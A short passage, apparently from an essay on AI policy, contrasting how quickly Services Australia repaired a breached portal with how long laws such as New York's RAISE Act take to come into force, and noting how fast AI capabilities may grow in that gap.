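The amount of warning people need depends on what they have to do with it. Services Australia's staff were already repairing the portal on 14 September, four days after the email arrived. Passing a law takes far longer. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, about 18 months before it takes effect. A capability that doubles every four months grows about 23-fold in that time. In Australia, the breach led to a taskforce and a rapid review, and Information Age reported on 1 December that the breach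 had strengthened the government's case for introducing an AI safety law in 2027.
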